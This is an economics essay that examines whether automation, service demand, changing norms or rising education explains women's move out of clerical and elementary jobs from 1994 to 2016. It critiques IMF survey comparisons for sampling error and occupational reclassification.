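# Why women moved out of clerical and elementary jobs, 1994–2016: automation, demand, norms and education

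## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Clerical work, such as typing, filing, bookkeeping and reception, employs many more women than men. *Is Technology Widening the Gender Gap?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and Khalid (2019), estimates that clerical jobs made up about 20 percent of women's employment and 8 percent of men's across 30 mostly rich countries in the 2010s. Much of this work follows fixed rules, which makes it relatively easy to automate with computers. In the United States in 1980, 44 percent of working women and 26 percent of working men had jobs in the third of occupations most exposed to automation, according to *Automation and Gender* by Cortés, Feng and colleagues (2023).

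*Gender, Technology, and the Future of Work* (Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2018) compared adult skills surveys from the mid-1990s and the 2010s in 17 countries. It found that employment had shifted from clerical jobs towards service, retail, technical and professional ones, more so for women than for men. The 2019 paper repeats the comparison and finds that employment also shifted away from elementary jobs (cleaners, kitchen helpers, labourers). Both studies describe women as "increasingly opting into" occupations safer from automation.

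Neither study tests what caused the shift. The calculation subtracts one set of occupational shares from another, and Brussevich and colleagues add only that the result is consistent with women's growing education. Women may have moved away from jobs that computers do well for reasons other than computers, because much else in their working lives was changing over the same years.

### Four candidate causes

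Automation is the obvious candidate. Computers became vastly cheaper, and they are good at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built a simple model of the effects. In their model, computers and people are interchangeable in routine work, so the wage for that work falls with the price of having a computer do it. Non-routine work becomes more valuable, because cheaper calculation and record-keeping make a manager or a lawyer more productive. Each worker compares what she could earn in each kind of work. If n is her output in non-routine work and r her output in routine work, she stays in routine work only while n/r is below the ratio of the routine wage to the non-routine wage. Cheaper computers lower that ratio, and the workers whose n/r was just below it are the first to move to non-routine work.

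The automation account therefore predicts that clerks leave where their work is most rule-bound, and that those with the best alternatives leave first. Men in equally routine jobs should also face pressure to leave. Movers should end up in work that computers do badly, which includes professional jobs as well as cleaning and care. The model assumes that everyone keeps working, so it leaves out people who drop out of the labour force.

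If the account is right, change should have been slight before the 1970s and faster afterwards. American data roughly fit this pattern. Autor and colleagues scored jobs by their routine cognitive content (rule-based work done mainly with the mind) on a scale whose average was 50 in 1960. The average for women's jobs rose from 53.8 to 57.5 during the 1960s. In a later run of surveys, it fell from 54.8 in 1980 to 41.6 in 1998, while the men's average fell only from 50.0 to 46.6. The change from rising to falling scores for women came at about the right time for computers to be the cause, though other causes could have produced a similar change.

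Growing demand for services could reduce clerical work's share of women's jobs even if few clerks leave. An ageing population needs more nurses and care workers whatever happens to the price of computers, and women entering the labour market may take those jobs instead of clerical ones. If this explains the shift, its timing should follow population ageing and spending on health and schools, and women's employment should grow in hospitals, classrooms and care homes at every level of pay. Cortés and colleagues point to registered nurses and health aides in the United States, whose share of women's employment between 1980 and 2017 did much better than the routine content of their work would predict.

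A third possibility is that many women did clerical work because better jobs were closed to them. Cortés and colleagues list several changes that could have opened those jobs: laws against discrimination, shifting gender norms, later childbearing, and household technology that cut the hours of domestic work. On this account, the women who leave or never enter clerical work are those whom employers or family duties had kept out of other jobs they could do. Men have no such reason to move. The shift should begin before the personal computer, because these barriers were already falling in the 1960s and 1970s. It should be largest in younger generations and lead into occupations that men had dominated, such as law, medicine and management. Falling barriers would explain little of any rise in care or shop work, which had always been open to women.

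Rising education could also explain the decline in clerical work. If more women finish university, fewer remain in the group from which employers recruit typists, so clerical work declines even if prospects stay the same for women with a given level of schooling. In that case, the fall should largely disappear when women with the same education are compared over time, and its pace should follow the arrival of better-educated generations. Women should also move into jobs that require degrees or technical training, so education alone does not explain the growth of low-paid service work well.

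Autor and colleagues ran a version of this check on the whole American workforce. They found the shift away from routine tasks at every level of education and among both sexes, and concluded that neither rising schooling nor women's stronger attachment to work was the main explanation. This is evidence against education as the full explanation. But they studied the task content of all jobs up to 1998, so their result does not show how much of women's later move out of clerical work came from schooling.

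All four accounts predict that women would move into professional work, so the fact that they did does little to distinguish between them. Evidence is more useful on the points where the predictions differ, which are whether men in routine jobs also moved, whether the change was larger in places with more routine work, whether it began before computers became cheap, and whether it still appears among women with the same education. Cortés and colleagues found that women's employment in clerical occupations fell significantly more than the task content of those occupations would predict, which suggests that more than one cause was involved.

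### Tasks, occupations and the routine index

An occupation, such as secretary or nurse, is made up of tasks. A secretary types and files letters, but she also calms angry callers and decides which of two meetings can wait. Computers take over tasks, and an occupation shrinks only if those tasks were most of what employers were paying for. Computers can replace some of a worker's functions without matching everything the worker does. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which replaced many of a bank teller's functions even though they couldn't check a signature or make conversation.

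Economists usually sort tasks into three types:

- Routine tasks follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down. Record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly belong here.
- Abstract tasks call for analysis, persuasion or the management of other people, as in medical diagnosis or legal writing.
- Manual tasks, in the sense used here, are physical or in-person jobs that resist such rules, like cleaning a building or driving a truck.

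A task is "routine" in this sense if someone can state the rules for doing it, whether or not it is easy or dull. Most adults find it easy to drive through city traffic or read scrawled handwriting, but Autor and colleagues classed both as non-routine because nobody could state the rules. Machine learning has since moved that boundary, because it lets computers pick up a skill from examples without anyone writing the rules down. But for most of the period from 1994 to 2016, office computers followed written instructions, so the older boundary is the right one for explaining how they affected clerks.

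To rank whole occupations, researchers combine the three types into an index of routine task intensity, or RTI. The standard version, which Cortés and colleagues take from earlier work by David Autor and David Dorn, is

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract),

where ln is the natural logarithm and each term is an occupation's score for that type of task. The scores come from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations. The routine score, for instance, combines finger dexterity with the need to work to set limits and standards.

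In an invented example with tasks scored out of ten, a typist's job gets 8 for routine, 2 for manual and 2 for abstract tasks. Its RTI is ln 8 − ln 2 − ln 2 = 2.08 − 0.69 − 0.69, or about 0.69 (the terms are rounded). A nurse's job gets 4, 5 and 6, so its RTI is ln 4 − ln 5 − ln 6 = 1.39 − 1.61 − 1.79, or about −2.01. The typist's job therefore ranks as far more routine. The two values are meaningful only relative to each other, because scoring the tasks out of a hundred would shift both by the same amount and leave the gap of about 2.7 unchanged.

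The formula gives office jobs high scores partly because they involve little physical work. If the typist's manual score fell from 2 to 1, her RTI would double to 1.39, although her typing would be no easier to automate.

The IMF studies use a different version, in which Brussevich and colleagues subtract the abstract and manual scores from the routine score without logarithms and calculate the result for each worker from her own survey answers. Their routine score depends largely on whether she can change how she does her work and whether she learns anything on the job, which is quite different from whether a programmer could write down the rules. The choice of measure matters for the claim that women moved to safer jobs. On the IMF index, women in service and shop jobs score 0.49, well below the 0.60 of female clerks. But the 2019 paper's estimates of future automation, which are based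 on expert judgements of what machines could do, put service and retail work at the highest risk of all.

### What "caused by automation" means

Measuring how much of the move automation caused means comparing the jobs women held in 2016 with those they would have held if computers had not become cheaper but laws, schools, families and the age of the population had still changed as they did. Autor and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as two identical economies that do not trade with each other, with the price of computing collapsing in only one. The difference between them afterwards would be the effect of computers.

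Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers look for substitutes. Cortés and colleagues compare American local labour markets that started with more routine work to those that started with less. This can show whether greater exposure led to a greater shift, but it can't show any effect that cheap computers had equally everywhere.

Another approach is to build a model economy and change only the technology. Guido Matias Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu did this for the United States in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*. They found that better automation technology alone explained a relatively small part of the fall in routine employment and the rise in low-paid manual work and non-employment, taken together. This result depends on the model being roughly right. They also did not study the move into professional jobs, which is a large part of what happened to women.

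### Shares, numbers and individual women

The IMF comparison uses employment shares, meaning the percentage of employed women who work in each occupation. An occupation's share can fall even as the number of women in it rises. Suppose 25 of 100 employed women are clerks, and twenty years later 26 of 130 are. The clerical share has dropped from 25 to 20 percent, although there is one more clerk. Growth in nursing or teaching can produce this result even if computers replace no clerks.

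Shares also leave out women who stop working. If five of the 25 clerks among the 100 women lose their jobs and leave the labour force, the clerical share falls from 25 to about 21 percent. If 30 of the women were professionals, their share rises from 30 to nearly 32 percent, although no employer has hired another professional. This looks like a small move from clerical to professional work. Cortés and colleagues avoid this error in their local comparisons by counting people outside the labour force as a separate category.

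A fall in the share also does not show that individual women changed jobs, because the two rounds of surveys covered different people. The difference between the rounds is a net shift, which could arise because clerks retrained as technicians or because clerks retired and their daughters never took up the work.

Evidence on routine jobs, for men and women together, favours the second explanation. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, reports that routine jobs declined mainly because people without work moved into them at a lower rate. Changes in the rate at which people quit or lost these jobs explain very little of the decline. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that changes in young people's behaviour mattered most. If clerical work followed the same pattern, phrases like "opting into"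 safer jobs describe a difference between generations better than they describe women deciding to leave clerical jobs.

### Why the causes need not add up to 100 percent

The four causes also act through one another. A girl may stay in education because she sees office jobs disappearing, and Cortés and colleagues found that college completion rose more in places more exposed to automation. Her degree then shapes her career, but automation is part of the reason she has it.

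Suppose, as an invented example, that the clerical share of women's employment fell by 7 points. With better education but no cheaper computers, it would have fallen by 3, so automation accounts for 4 points. With cheaper computers but no better education, it would have fallen by 2, so education accounts for 5. These contributions add up to 9 points, or 129 percent of the fall. The total exceeds 100 percent because 2 of the points required both causes and so count toward each.

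Statistical adjustment does not remove the difficulty. In some of their estimates, Cortés and colleagues control for local conditions such as the size of the service sector and the share of married women graduates who work, a proxy for gender norms. They warn that automation may itself have changed some of these conditions. If it did, controlling for them would remove part of the effect they want to measure, but leaving them out risks attributing to automation changes that had other causes.

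## What the 1994–2016 figures show and how reliable they are

The IMF comparison uses people's occupations as recorded in two surveys of adult skills. The first, the International Adult Literacy Survey (IALS), ran in 22 countries between 1994 and 1998. Its successor, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), covered people aged 16 to 65. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran PIAAC in two rounds between 2011 and 2016. Both surveys also tested how well adults read and handle information.

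Brussevich and colleagues compared each country's employment shares in the two surveys, separately for women and men. The earliest fieldwork was in 1994 and the latest in 2016, so the gap between a country's two surveys could be anywhere from 13 to 22 years. Some of the variation between countries may reflect the length of this gap.

The 2018 note gives the number of countries as 17, but its list of sample sizes has IALS figures for only 15. The other two are probably New Zealand and Norway, which took part in both surveys and appear elsewhere in the results but are missing from the list.

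### What the IMF studies found

The 2018 note charts the shift from clerical work to service, technical and professional jobs, and shows the range for each occupation from the lowest country value to the highest. Most job growth was in highly skilled work, and women benefited from it more than men did.

The text describes this pattern in words, without percentages or margins of error. The intervals show the spread between countries, not margins of error, and one unusual survey can set either end.

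Brussevich and colleagues (2019) repeat the chart and call the method a "shift-share analysis". That term usually means splitting a change into parts, such as the growth of whole industries and the changes inside them, but the chart makes no such split.

The 2019 paper gives a more detailed breakdown of women's jobs in the 2010s. In its table for all 30 PIAAC countries, 30 percent of employed women were professionals and 21 percent were technicians or associate professionals, a group that includes laboratory technicians and many administrators. Clerical work and service and sales work each employed 18 percent, although the text rounds both up to 20. Managers made up 8 percent, compared with 15 percent of men.

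Individual countries vary widely around these averages. In Norway in 2011, only 8.8 percent of employed women did clerical work and 33 percent worked in services and sales, according to Statistics Norway's *Employed persons, by occupation and sex (LFS)* (2012).

In the IMF table, just 2 percent of women work in elementary jobs, which looks low. Even in Norway, a rich country with a highly educated workforce, 5.6 percent of women are in a residual group made up largely of elementary jobs. One country can't prove a 30-country average wrong, but the gap suggests the IMF sample may have missed many cleaners and kitchen helpers. If so, a fall in the elementary share between the two surveys could partly reflect a change in who answered.

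### Younger and older women

The 2019 paper also compares women aged 20 to 39 with women aged 40 to 65, using only PIAAC data. The table below shows those shares alongside the paper's estimates of automation risk for women of all ages. A worker counts as high-risk if there is an estimated chance of at least 70 percent that machines could take over her job within two decades.

| Occupation | Share of employed women aged 40–65 (%) | Share of employed women aged 20–39 (%) | Women in the occupation at high risk (%) |
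|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 26.4 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 23.6 | 21.1 | 4 |
| Clerical | 21.5 | 19.4 | 16 |
| Service and sales | 15.4 | 21.2 | 25 |
| Managers | 8.8 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Plant and machine operators | 1.8 | 1.2 | 31 |
| Elementary | 1.5 | 1.8 | 38 |
| Craft and trade | 1.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Brussevich and colleagues read these shares as consistent with their chart, because younger women do less clerical work and more professional work. Both differences are only about two points, while the difference in service and sales work is nearly six. Technical work is less common among younger women, although the chart shows it growing, and elementary work is slightly more common.

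The table also casts doubt on the idea that women are moving into safer jobs. If the risk in each occupation is the same at every age, multiplying the shares by the risks puts 9.9 percent of the older women and 10.9 percent of the younger ones at high risk of automation. More of the younger women do professional work, which lowers their overall risk slightly, but more also work in shops, restaurants and care, which raises it by a larger amount. On these estimates, women in shop jobs are more likely to be at high risk than women in office jobs.

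This comparison, however, mixes the effects of age and generation. Some women in their early twenties work in shops while they study and will be teachers or accountants at 40. Promotion to management also tends to come late, and Brussevich and colleagues suggest that this probably explains the low share of managers among younger women. They warn that PIAAC does not follow the same people over time, so the differences could reflect what happens to women as they age, including career setbacks from having children. The age comparison is therefore weak evidence of change between generations, either towards safer work or away from it.

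### Where the two versions disagree

The 2018 note and the 2019 paper use the same surveys and almost the same chart, but they describe the results differently. The note calls the increase in women "in managerial and professional roles" particularly encouraging. The paper reports "no significant increase" in women among legislators, senior officials and managers, and its conclusion praises only the growth in professional roles. The two statements may be compatible, since the share of women in management could have risen by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

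The paper also contradicts itself on services. It describes women moving towards service work in its introduction and its discussion of the chart, but in its conclusion it welcomes a move "away from clerical and service positions". The first description fits the age comparison and the 2018 note, so the conclusion is probably a mistake. The contradiction matters because the paper's own risk estimates are high for service work.

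The only support for the claim that women moved out of elementary jobs is one sentence in the paper's introduction. The discussion of the chart mentions only clerical jobs, as does the 2018 note. By the 2010s, about one woman in fifty held an elementary job.

### How much could be chance

The chance error in these comparisons depends on how many women each survey reached. For the United States, the IMF studies list 2,697 people in IALS and 3,560 in PIAAC, men and women together. If 46 percent were women, roughly their share of the American workforce, that leaves about 1,240 and 1,640 women. The standard error of a change in the clerical share is

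√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the clerical shares in the two surveys and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of women.

Suppose the surveys found that the share fell from 25 to 20 percent. The standard error of that fall would be about 1.6 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.1 points. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points.

That is a best case, because it assumes that everyone on the list had a job and that the surveys picked people entirely at random. National surveys often interview people in clusters of neighbouring homes, and neighbours tend to have similar jobs. If clustering doubled the variance, the margin would grow to about 4.4 points, and the true fall could be from under one point to more than nine.

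Comparing women with men adds the error in the men's figures. With about 8 percent of men in clerical work, the margin of error on the difference between the change in women's share and the change in men's is about 3.6 points, even with random sampling. So the American samples alone could not show that women's clerical share fell two or three points more than men's.

Some other countries had much smaller samples. The IALS sample for Germany has 1,141 people, perhaps 525 of them women, so the same five-point fall would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points. Sampling error also widens the country intervals in the IMF chart. Even if the clerical share had fallen by exactly five points in every country, chance would typically leave about six points between the largest and smallest measured falls, so a wide interval is poor evidence that countries really differed.

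The average across countries is far more precise than the figure for any single country, because chance errors in different countries partly cancel out. If each of the 15 listed countries counts equally, the margin of error on an average five-point fall is a little under one point, or about 1.2 points if clustering doubled the variance. Chance is therefore only a minor problem for the overall decline in clerical work, though it is a serious one for claims about single countries.

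### How a new classification could imitate the shift

Averaging does not remove an error that pushes every country's figures in the same direction, and a change in how jobs are classified could have caused such an error. Statisticians compare jobs across countries using the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), maintained by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. IALS took place when the 1988 version was in use, but the 2019 paper sorts its PIAAC workers into groups from the 2008 version.

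The ten broadest groups stayed the same, but some jobs moved between them. The ILO's *Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)* (2007) lists most of the moves below. A correspondence table from the United Nations (2007) adds the detail on fast-food workers. Both documents describe a draft, but the final version kept these changes.

| Job | Group under the 1988 version | Group under the 2008 version |
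|---|---|---|
| Cashiers and ticket sellers | Clerks | Service and sales |
| Specialised and executive secretaries | Clerks, in part | Associate professionals |
| Office supervisors | Clerks, in general | Associate professionals |
| Primary and pre-primary teachers | Professionals or associate professionals | Professionals |
| Street food vendors, door-to-door and telephone sellers | Elementary | Service and sales |
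| Most doorkeepers and watchmen | Elementary | Service and sales |
| Fast-food preparers | Service and sales | Elementary |

Many of these moves happened because the ILO based skill more on the tasks in a job and less on the qualifications required for it in the 2008 version. Under the 1988 version, a primary teacher could be a professional in one country and an associate professional in another, depending on how long teachers trained there. Both are professionals under the 2008 version. The ILO similarly changed the distinction between professional and associate professional nurses to depend on the work they do. It moved specialised secretaries up because their work requires more skill than general secretarial work, and it gave office supervisors a separate category for the same reason.

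In a hypothetical group of 100 employed women, 25 are clerks under the old codes, including three supermarket cashiers and two executive secretaries. The new codes move the cashiers to service and sales work and the secretaries to associate professional work, so the clerical share drops from 25 to 20 percent. This looks like a move from clerical work to services and technical jobs, although nobody has changed jobs.

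The new codes would also produce changes that resemble the other parts of the IMF result. Reclassified teachers would raise the professional share, and reclassified vendors and watchmen would lower the elementary share, though reclassified fast-food workers would raise it. Because most cashiers, secretaries and primary teachers are women, the shift would also look larger for women than for men.

Neither IMF study mentions an adjustment for the new codes. The 2018 note says only that it "link[s] trend data from the IALS to the PIAAC", which may have involved some recoding, but it does not describe any. The 2019 paper uses several group names from the 1988 version, such as "legislators, senior officials and managers", but puts job categories from the 2008 version under them. Matching group names across the two surveys would not have ensured that the groups covered the same jobs.

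The effect of the new occupational codes probably varied by country. Statistics Norway has published two counts of the same 2.54 million workers, men and women together, apparently one under the new codes and one under the old. Professionals make up 25 percent of workers (642,000) in the new count and 13 percent (339,000) in the old. Technicians and associate professionals make up 16 percent in the new count and 25 percent in the old. The new codes alone could therefore have nearly doubled the professional share in Norway.

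In the same counts, clerical work employs about 170,000 people under both sets of codes, which suggests that the change of codes had little effect on its total in Norway. Service and sales work is smaller under the new codes, at 557,000 against 600,000, although the transfer of cashiers should have made it larger. Norway's national version of the old codes may have already counted many cashiers as shop workers, and other jobs may have moved out of the group. In other countries, the effect on clerical work would depend on how national statisticians had classified cashiers and secretaries before the change. Judging by the Norwegian figures, the size of the reported growth in professional work is the least reliable part of the IMF comparison, but the figures don't settle whether professional work grew or shrank.

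Recoding also complicates the disagreement about managers. In Statistics Finland's table for converting the old groups into the new ones, most jobs from the old managers' group stay in management, but some move to service and sales, clerical or technical work. In the Norwegian counts, there are 165,000 managers under the new codes and 170,000 under the old. Such a loss could hide a small real rise in women's share of management jobs, but it doesn't explain why two studies of the same surveys described the change differently.

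### What larger American sources show

American data provide a check on the small samples and changing codes. *Occupations by gender*, from the think tank American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM), uses data on employed people aged 25 to 54 from the Current Population Survey, the US government's regular household survey of work. The occupation codes come from IPUMS, a data archive that has made them consistent over time, so jobs should not move between groups when the government revises its categories.

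Office and administrative work fell from 30 percent of these women's employment in 1968 to about 14 percent in 2024, while production work, most of it in factories, fell from 17 to 3 percent. Healthcare practitioners and technicians rose from 5 to 12 percent, and management rose from 6 to 14 percent. A large survey with consistent occupation codes thus shows both the clerical decline and women's move into skilled work. The growth in management gives the 2018 IMF note some support for the United States, but these figures span a much longer period than the IMF's, and a good part of the rise may have come before 1994.

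The same source shows that men made up about 65 percent of prime-age workers in the United States in 1968 and 54 percent in 1992, and that their share has hardly moved since. Women's mass entry into paid work there was therefore largely over before the IMF comparison begins. Shifts in American women's jobs after 1994 came mostly from changes in the work women did rather than from growth in their share of the workforce.

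A second American comparison covers years closer to the IMF's. In *Women Have Been Hit Hard by the Loss of Routine Jobs, Too* (2020), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, the economists Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz followed prime-age men and women from 1970 to 2019, focusing on the years after 2000, when routine employment began to fall in earnest.

Administrative support jobs employed more than 10 million prime-age women in the 1990s and early 2000s, but only about 7.5 million by 2019. Any fall in clerical work's share of women's employment during the 1990s therefore came mainly from growth in other occupations, whereas after the early 2000s the number of clerical jobs fell. The IMF comparison combines both periods into a single change.

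Abel and Deitz also measured administrative support as a share of all prime-age women, including those without jobs, and found that it fell by 4.6 percentage points from 2000 to 2019. About three-quarters of American women in this age group had jobs in both years, so the share of employed women in administrative support fell by roughly six points, from about 22 percent to 16. That is larger than the margin of error in the American part of the IMF comparison, but not by much. A survey as small as the IMF's could have found a fall of three points or of nine.

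Figures for all women also include those who left work, whom the IMF shares omit. The share of prime-age women outside the labour force rose by about 2 points between 2000 and 2019. Healthcare jobs grew strongly, particularly in nursing and care work, and low-skilled service jobs also grew. Liberty Street Economics did not track individuals, so its figures cannot show how many former clerks became nurses, took lower-paid work or stopped working. They do show that moves into better jobs cannot account for the whole fall in women's clerical work.

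Administrative support employed between 5 and 6 percent of working prime-age men throughout, and the number of men in these jobs grew slightly in recent decades. Men instead lost jobs in production, which fell from over 20 percent of their employment to 7 percent. Between 2000 and 2019, prime-age women lost about 3.5 million jobs in production and administrative support combined, while men lost about one million.

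The share of men in administrative support held steady, which automation alone does not easily explain, because computers should have threatened male clerks as well. Men may have held jobs within the category that computers did less to replace, such as stock or dispatch work, but data on broad occupational groups cannot show whether they did. The data do show that the American decline in clerical work was overwhelmingly a decline in women's jobs, which is consistent with the IMF finding that women's work changed more.

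The finding that women moved into services is also reliable, because it appears in the IMF chart, the comparison of younger and older women, and the New York Fed figures. Students' part-time jobs cannot explain much of the American growth in service work, because few people aged 25 to 54 are full-time students.

American figures do not similarly support the move away from elementary jobs. American statistics usually include cleaning and kitchen work, which ISCO counts as elementary, among the low-skilled service jobs that grew after 2000. Cleaning could still have shrunk while waitressing or childcare grew, so growth in the broad category does not refute the IMF claim. But the evidence for the claim is weak, because the IMF sample contains few elementary workers and the 2008 codes moved many elementary jobs into other groups.

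## How computers replaced and changed clerical tasks

The decline in clerical work is the best documented part of the shift in women's jobs, and the part that the automation account explains in most detail. For a long time, though, new office machines created clerical jobs. A typewriter needs a typist, as the essay *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* points out, so cheaper written records meant more work for typists. Office and administrative support, the American category closest to clerical work, grew from less than 12 percent of US employment in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). By 2019, its share had fallen back to its 1950s level.

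The fall began at about the time personal computers reached offices. *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) cites survey figures showing that 46 percent of secretaries used a computer at work in 1984 and 77 percent in 1989. Autor and colleagues explain that computers, like typewriters, made businesses want more information processed, but had a different effect because they could do much of the processing without a clerk.

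### From cheaper computing to fewer clerks

Autor and colleagues express the mechanism as an equation for output, Q:

Q = (L + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

Here L is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, and N is non-routine work, which only people do. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much non-routine work matters to production. L and C appear as a simple sum because clerks and computers are interchangeable in routine work.

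Suppose β is 0.5, the two kinds of work pay equally at first, and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper. The routine wage falls by 10 percent to match the price of computing, and the non-routine wage rises by about 11 percent. Before the price fell, a clerk who is only 85 percent as productive in non-routine work as in routine work earned more by staying in routine work. Now she would earn 90 percent of her old wage by staying and about 94 percent by moving. The amount of routine work that firms use for each unit of non-routine work rises by about 23 percent, and computers supply all of the increase, so an office can send more letters while employing fewer typists.

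The equation leaves out manual work such as cleaning or care, which Autor and colleagues thought computers neither replaced nor improved much. So it can explain why a clerk might become a manager, but not why she might become a care worker.

Autor and colleagues tested whether employers with the most routine work buy the most computers, using data on 140 American industries. They measured the share of each industry's work that was routine in 1960, when hardly anyone used a computer at work. An industry whose share was 10 percentage points higher ranked, on average, 19 percentiles higher in computer use in 1997, with about 13 more computer users per 100 workers. The relationship is clear, but routine work in 1960 accounts for only a tenth of the variation in later computer use.

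From the 1970s to the 1990s, the industries that adopted computers fastest also moved furthest away from routine work and towards analytic work. This pattern did not exist in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that these industries were already changing for some other reason.

The results were similar for women and men, except that among women the link between computers and interactive work was too weak to distinguish from chance. Autor and colleagues measured interactive work by how far a job involves directing and planning activities, and women's jobs changed most on this measure. On a scale that averaged 50 for all workers in 1960, the interactive score of women's jobs rose from 40.4 in 1980 to 59.9 in 1998, while men's rose only from 61.4 to 63.9. Computers are therefore a better-supported explanation for women's move out of routine work than for their move into management.

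### Typing, filing, bookkeeping and reception

A typist turned dictation or a handwritten draft into a clean page, and a late correction could mean typing the page again. A word processor stores the text, so a correction takes seconds. Dillender and Forsythe also give the example of mail merge, which lets one office worker produce a mass mailing automatically. The employer can then give her other work or employ fewer people.

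Word processors also changed who did the typing. Manthorpe, in *The case of the disappearing secretary*, describes secretaries and clerks as the interface between managers and office machinery, because senior staff did not operate it themselves. Once managers had keyboards and wrote their own letters, they took over some of the typists' work. Part of what looks like automation was therefore a transfer of work between staff, which computers made easy.

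Filing consists almost entirely of following rules. A clerk orders documents by name or date and finds them again by the same rule, which is also how a database works. Deciding which documents to keep takes more judgement, but it was a small part of a filing clerk's day.

Bookkeeping tasks divide more evenly between software and people. Software can add columns, carry totals forward and compare two sets of records, but someone still has to find out why the records disagree or decide how to treat a payment that fits no category. Autor and colleagues say that responding to discrepancies becomes more valuable when computers take over the predictable tasks. A bookkeeper who spends most of her time on discrepancies does work closer to an accountant's than to that of the clerk who once filled in the ledger.

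Reception is the hardest of the four jobs to automate with written rules. Answering machines can take messages and automatic switchboards can direct calls, but neither can help a distressed visitor or a caller who doesn't know which department she needs. If tasks alone determined which jobs disappeared, typing and filing jobs would have disappeared first, while bookkeeping and reception jobs would have changed but lasted longer.

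### The jobs that vanished and the jobs that changed

Chuan and Zhang (2023), in *Non-college Occupations, Workplace Routinization, and the Gender Gap in College Enrollment*, used US census data and found that typists' share of labour fell by 95 percent between 1970 and 2000, while the share of secretaries and administrative assistants fell by 66 percent. The remaining secretaries and assistants took on tasks such as writing original documents and using spreadsheets, and a college degree became more valuable to applicants.

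Their study concentrates on young people who had finished high school, and the 66 percent fall probably applies only to them. Across the whole workforce, office and administrative support lost only about a quarter of its employment share between 1980 and 2016. Among working women aged 18 to 25, the share with office jobs fell from 42 percent in 1970 to 27 percent in 2000, a steeper decline but still well short of 66 percent.

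Chuan and Zhang also report that female-dominated non-college occupations fell from 34 percent of all non-college occupations in 1970 to 13 percent in 2000. They count an occupation as non-college if at least half its workers have no education beyond high school. Secretarial work could leave this group because secretaries lost their jobs or because more of them had been to college. Chuan and Zhang acknowledge that they deliberately combined the two effects in these figures. The decline therefore overstates how many jobs disappeared.

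Autor and colleagues show how much the secretary's job changed by comparing two editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the US Department of Labor's careers guide. According to the guide, secretaries in 1976 relieved their employers of routine duties, and most typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, many trained new staff and did research on the internet, and some of their responsibilities had once belonged to managers and professionals.

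Autor and colleagues used the government examiners' revisions to test whether this was typical. Between 1977 and 1991, the examiners rescored the tasks in occupations that covered about 73 percent of employment. Routine cognitive work fell most in the occupations where computer use rose most, while analytic and interactive work grew. Adjusting for changes in the shares of women and graduates in each occupation made little difference. Routine manual work, which includes tasks that need quick fingers, showed no such pattern.

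The clerical share of employment falls when typing jobs disappear, but it stays the same when a secretary starts to manage budgets, unless statisticians stop classifying her as a clerk. The 2008 version of ISCO made this change for executive secretaries. Some of the measured move into technical and associate professional work may therefore consist of women who stayed in the same job as it became more skilled.

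### Tasks and technology in job advertisements

Job advertisements provide a more continuous record than the examiners' reviews, which were infrequent and incomplete, because employers describe the work each time they recruit. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, collected about 7.8 million advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They counted words that indicate each type of task, such as "bookkeeping" and "calculating" for routine cognitive work, and used a language model to add words with similar meanings.

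| Type of task | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1950 | Mentions per 1,000 words, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Non-routine analytic | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Non-routine interactive | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Atalay and colleagues found that 88 percent of the overall shift in tasks since 1950 happened within job titles, as the work in each job changed. The other 12 percent came from changes in the mix of jobs, measured by the number of advertisements for each.

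Employers may mention a task to attract applicants rather than because it takes up much of the working day, and the advertisements come mostly from large cities. Atalay and colleagues checked for bias from the choice of newspapers and the urban sample and found little sign of it. A more serious limitation is that advertisements record only vacancies, so the counts show that employers asked for less routine work but not how many clerks lost their jobs or whether the workers were women.

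These counts also don't show whether technology caused the change. *New Technologies and the Labor Market* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same team, searched 4.2 million job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 for mentions of 48 technologies, from early mainframe computers to Microsoft Word. Advertisements that mentioned a new technology usually contained more words for analytic tasks and fewer for other tasks.

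Office software was an exception to the general finding about computers and analytic work. Advertisements that mentioned Microsoft Word, Excel or PowerPoint contained only slightly more analytic words, but they contained more interactive ones, such as "coordinating" and "presenting". This is consistent with secretaries moving from retyping drafts to organising meetings. The general finding therefore does not fully apply to clerks.

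The 2018 paper estimates the effects on employment with a model in which workers choose occupations according to what they do best. In that model, the 48 technologies together move workers out of routine tasks and widen the pay gap between graduates and others. Microsoft Office slightly narrows both that gap and the pay gap between men and women. The advertisements are direct evidence about tasks and technology, but the movement of workers is calculated from the model.

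Dillender and Forsythe come closest to observing all three. They used more than eight million online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs from 2007 and 2010–2016, and followed the same job title at the same firm over time. When a firm began to ask for new software in a job, it also asked for more skill and added tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. The Upjohn Institute, an American employment research organisation that published an earlier version of the study, notes that employers kept the old duties. The job became broader, which does not quite fit the simple account of machines taking over tasks.

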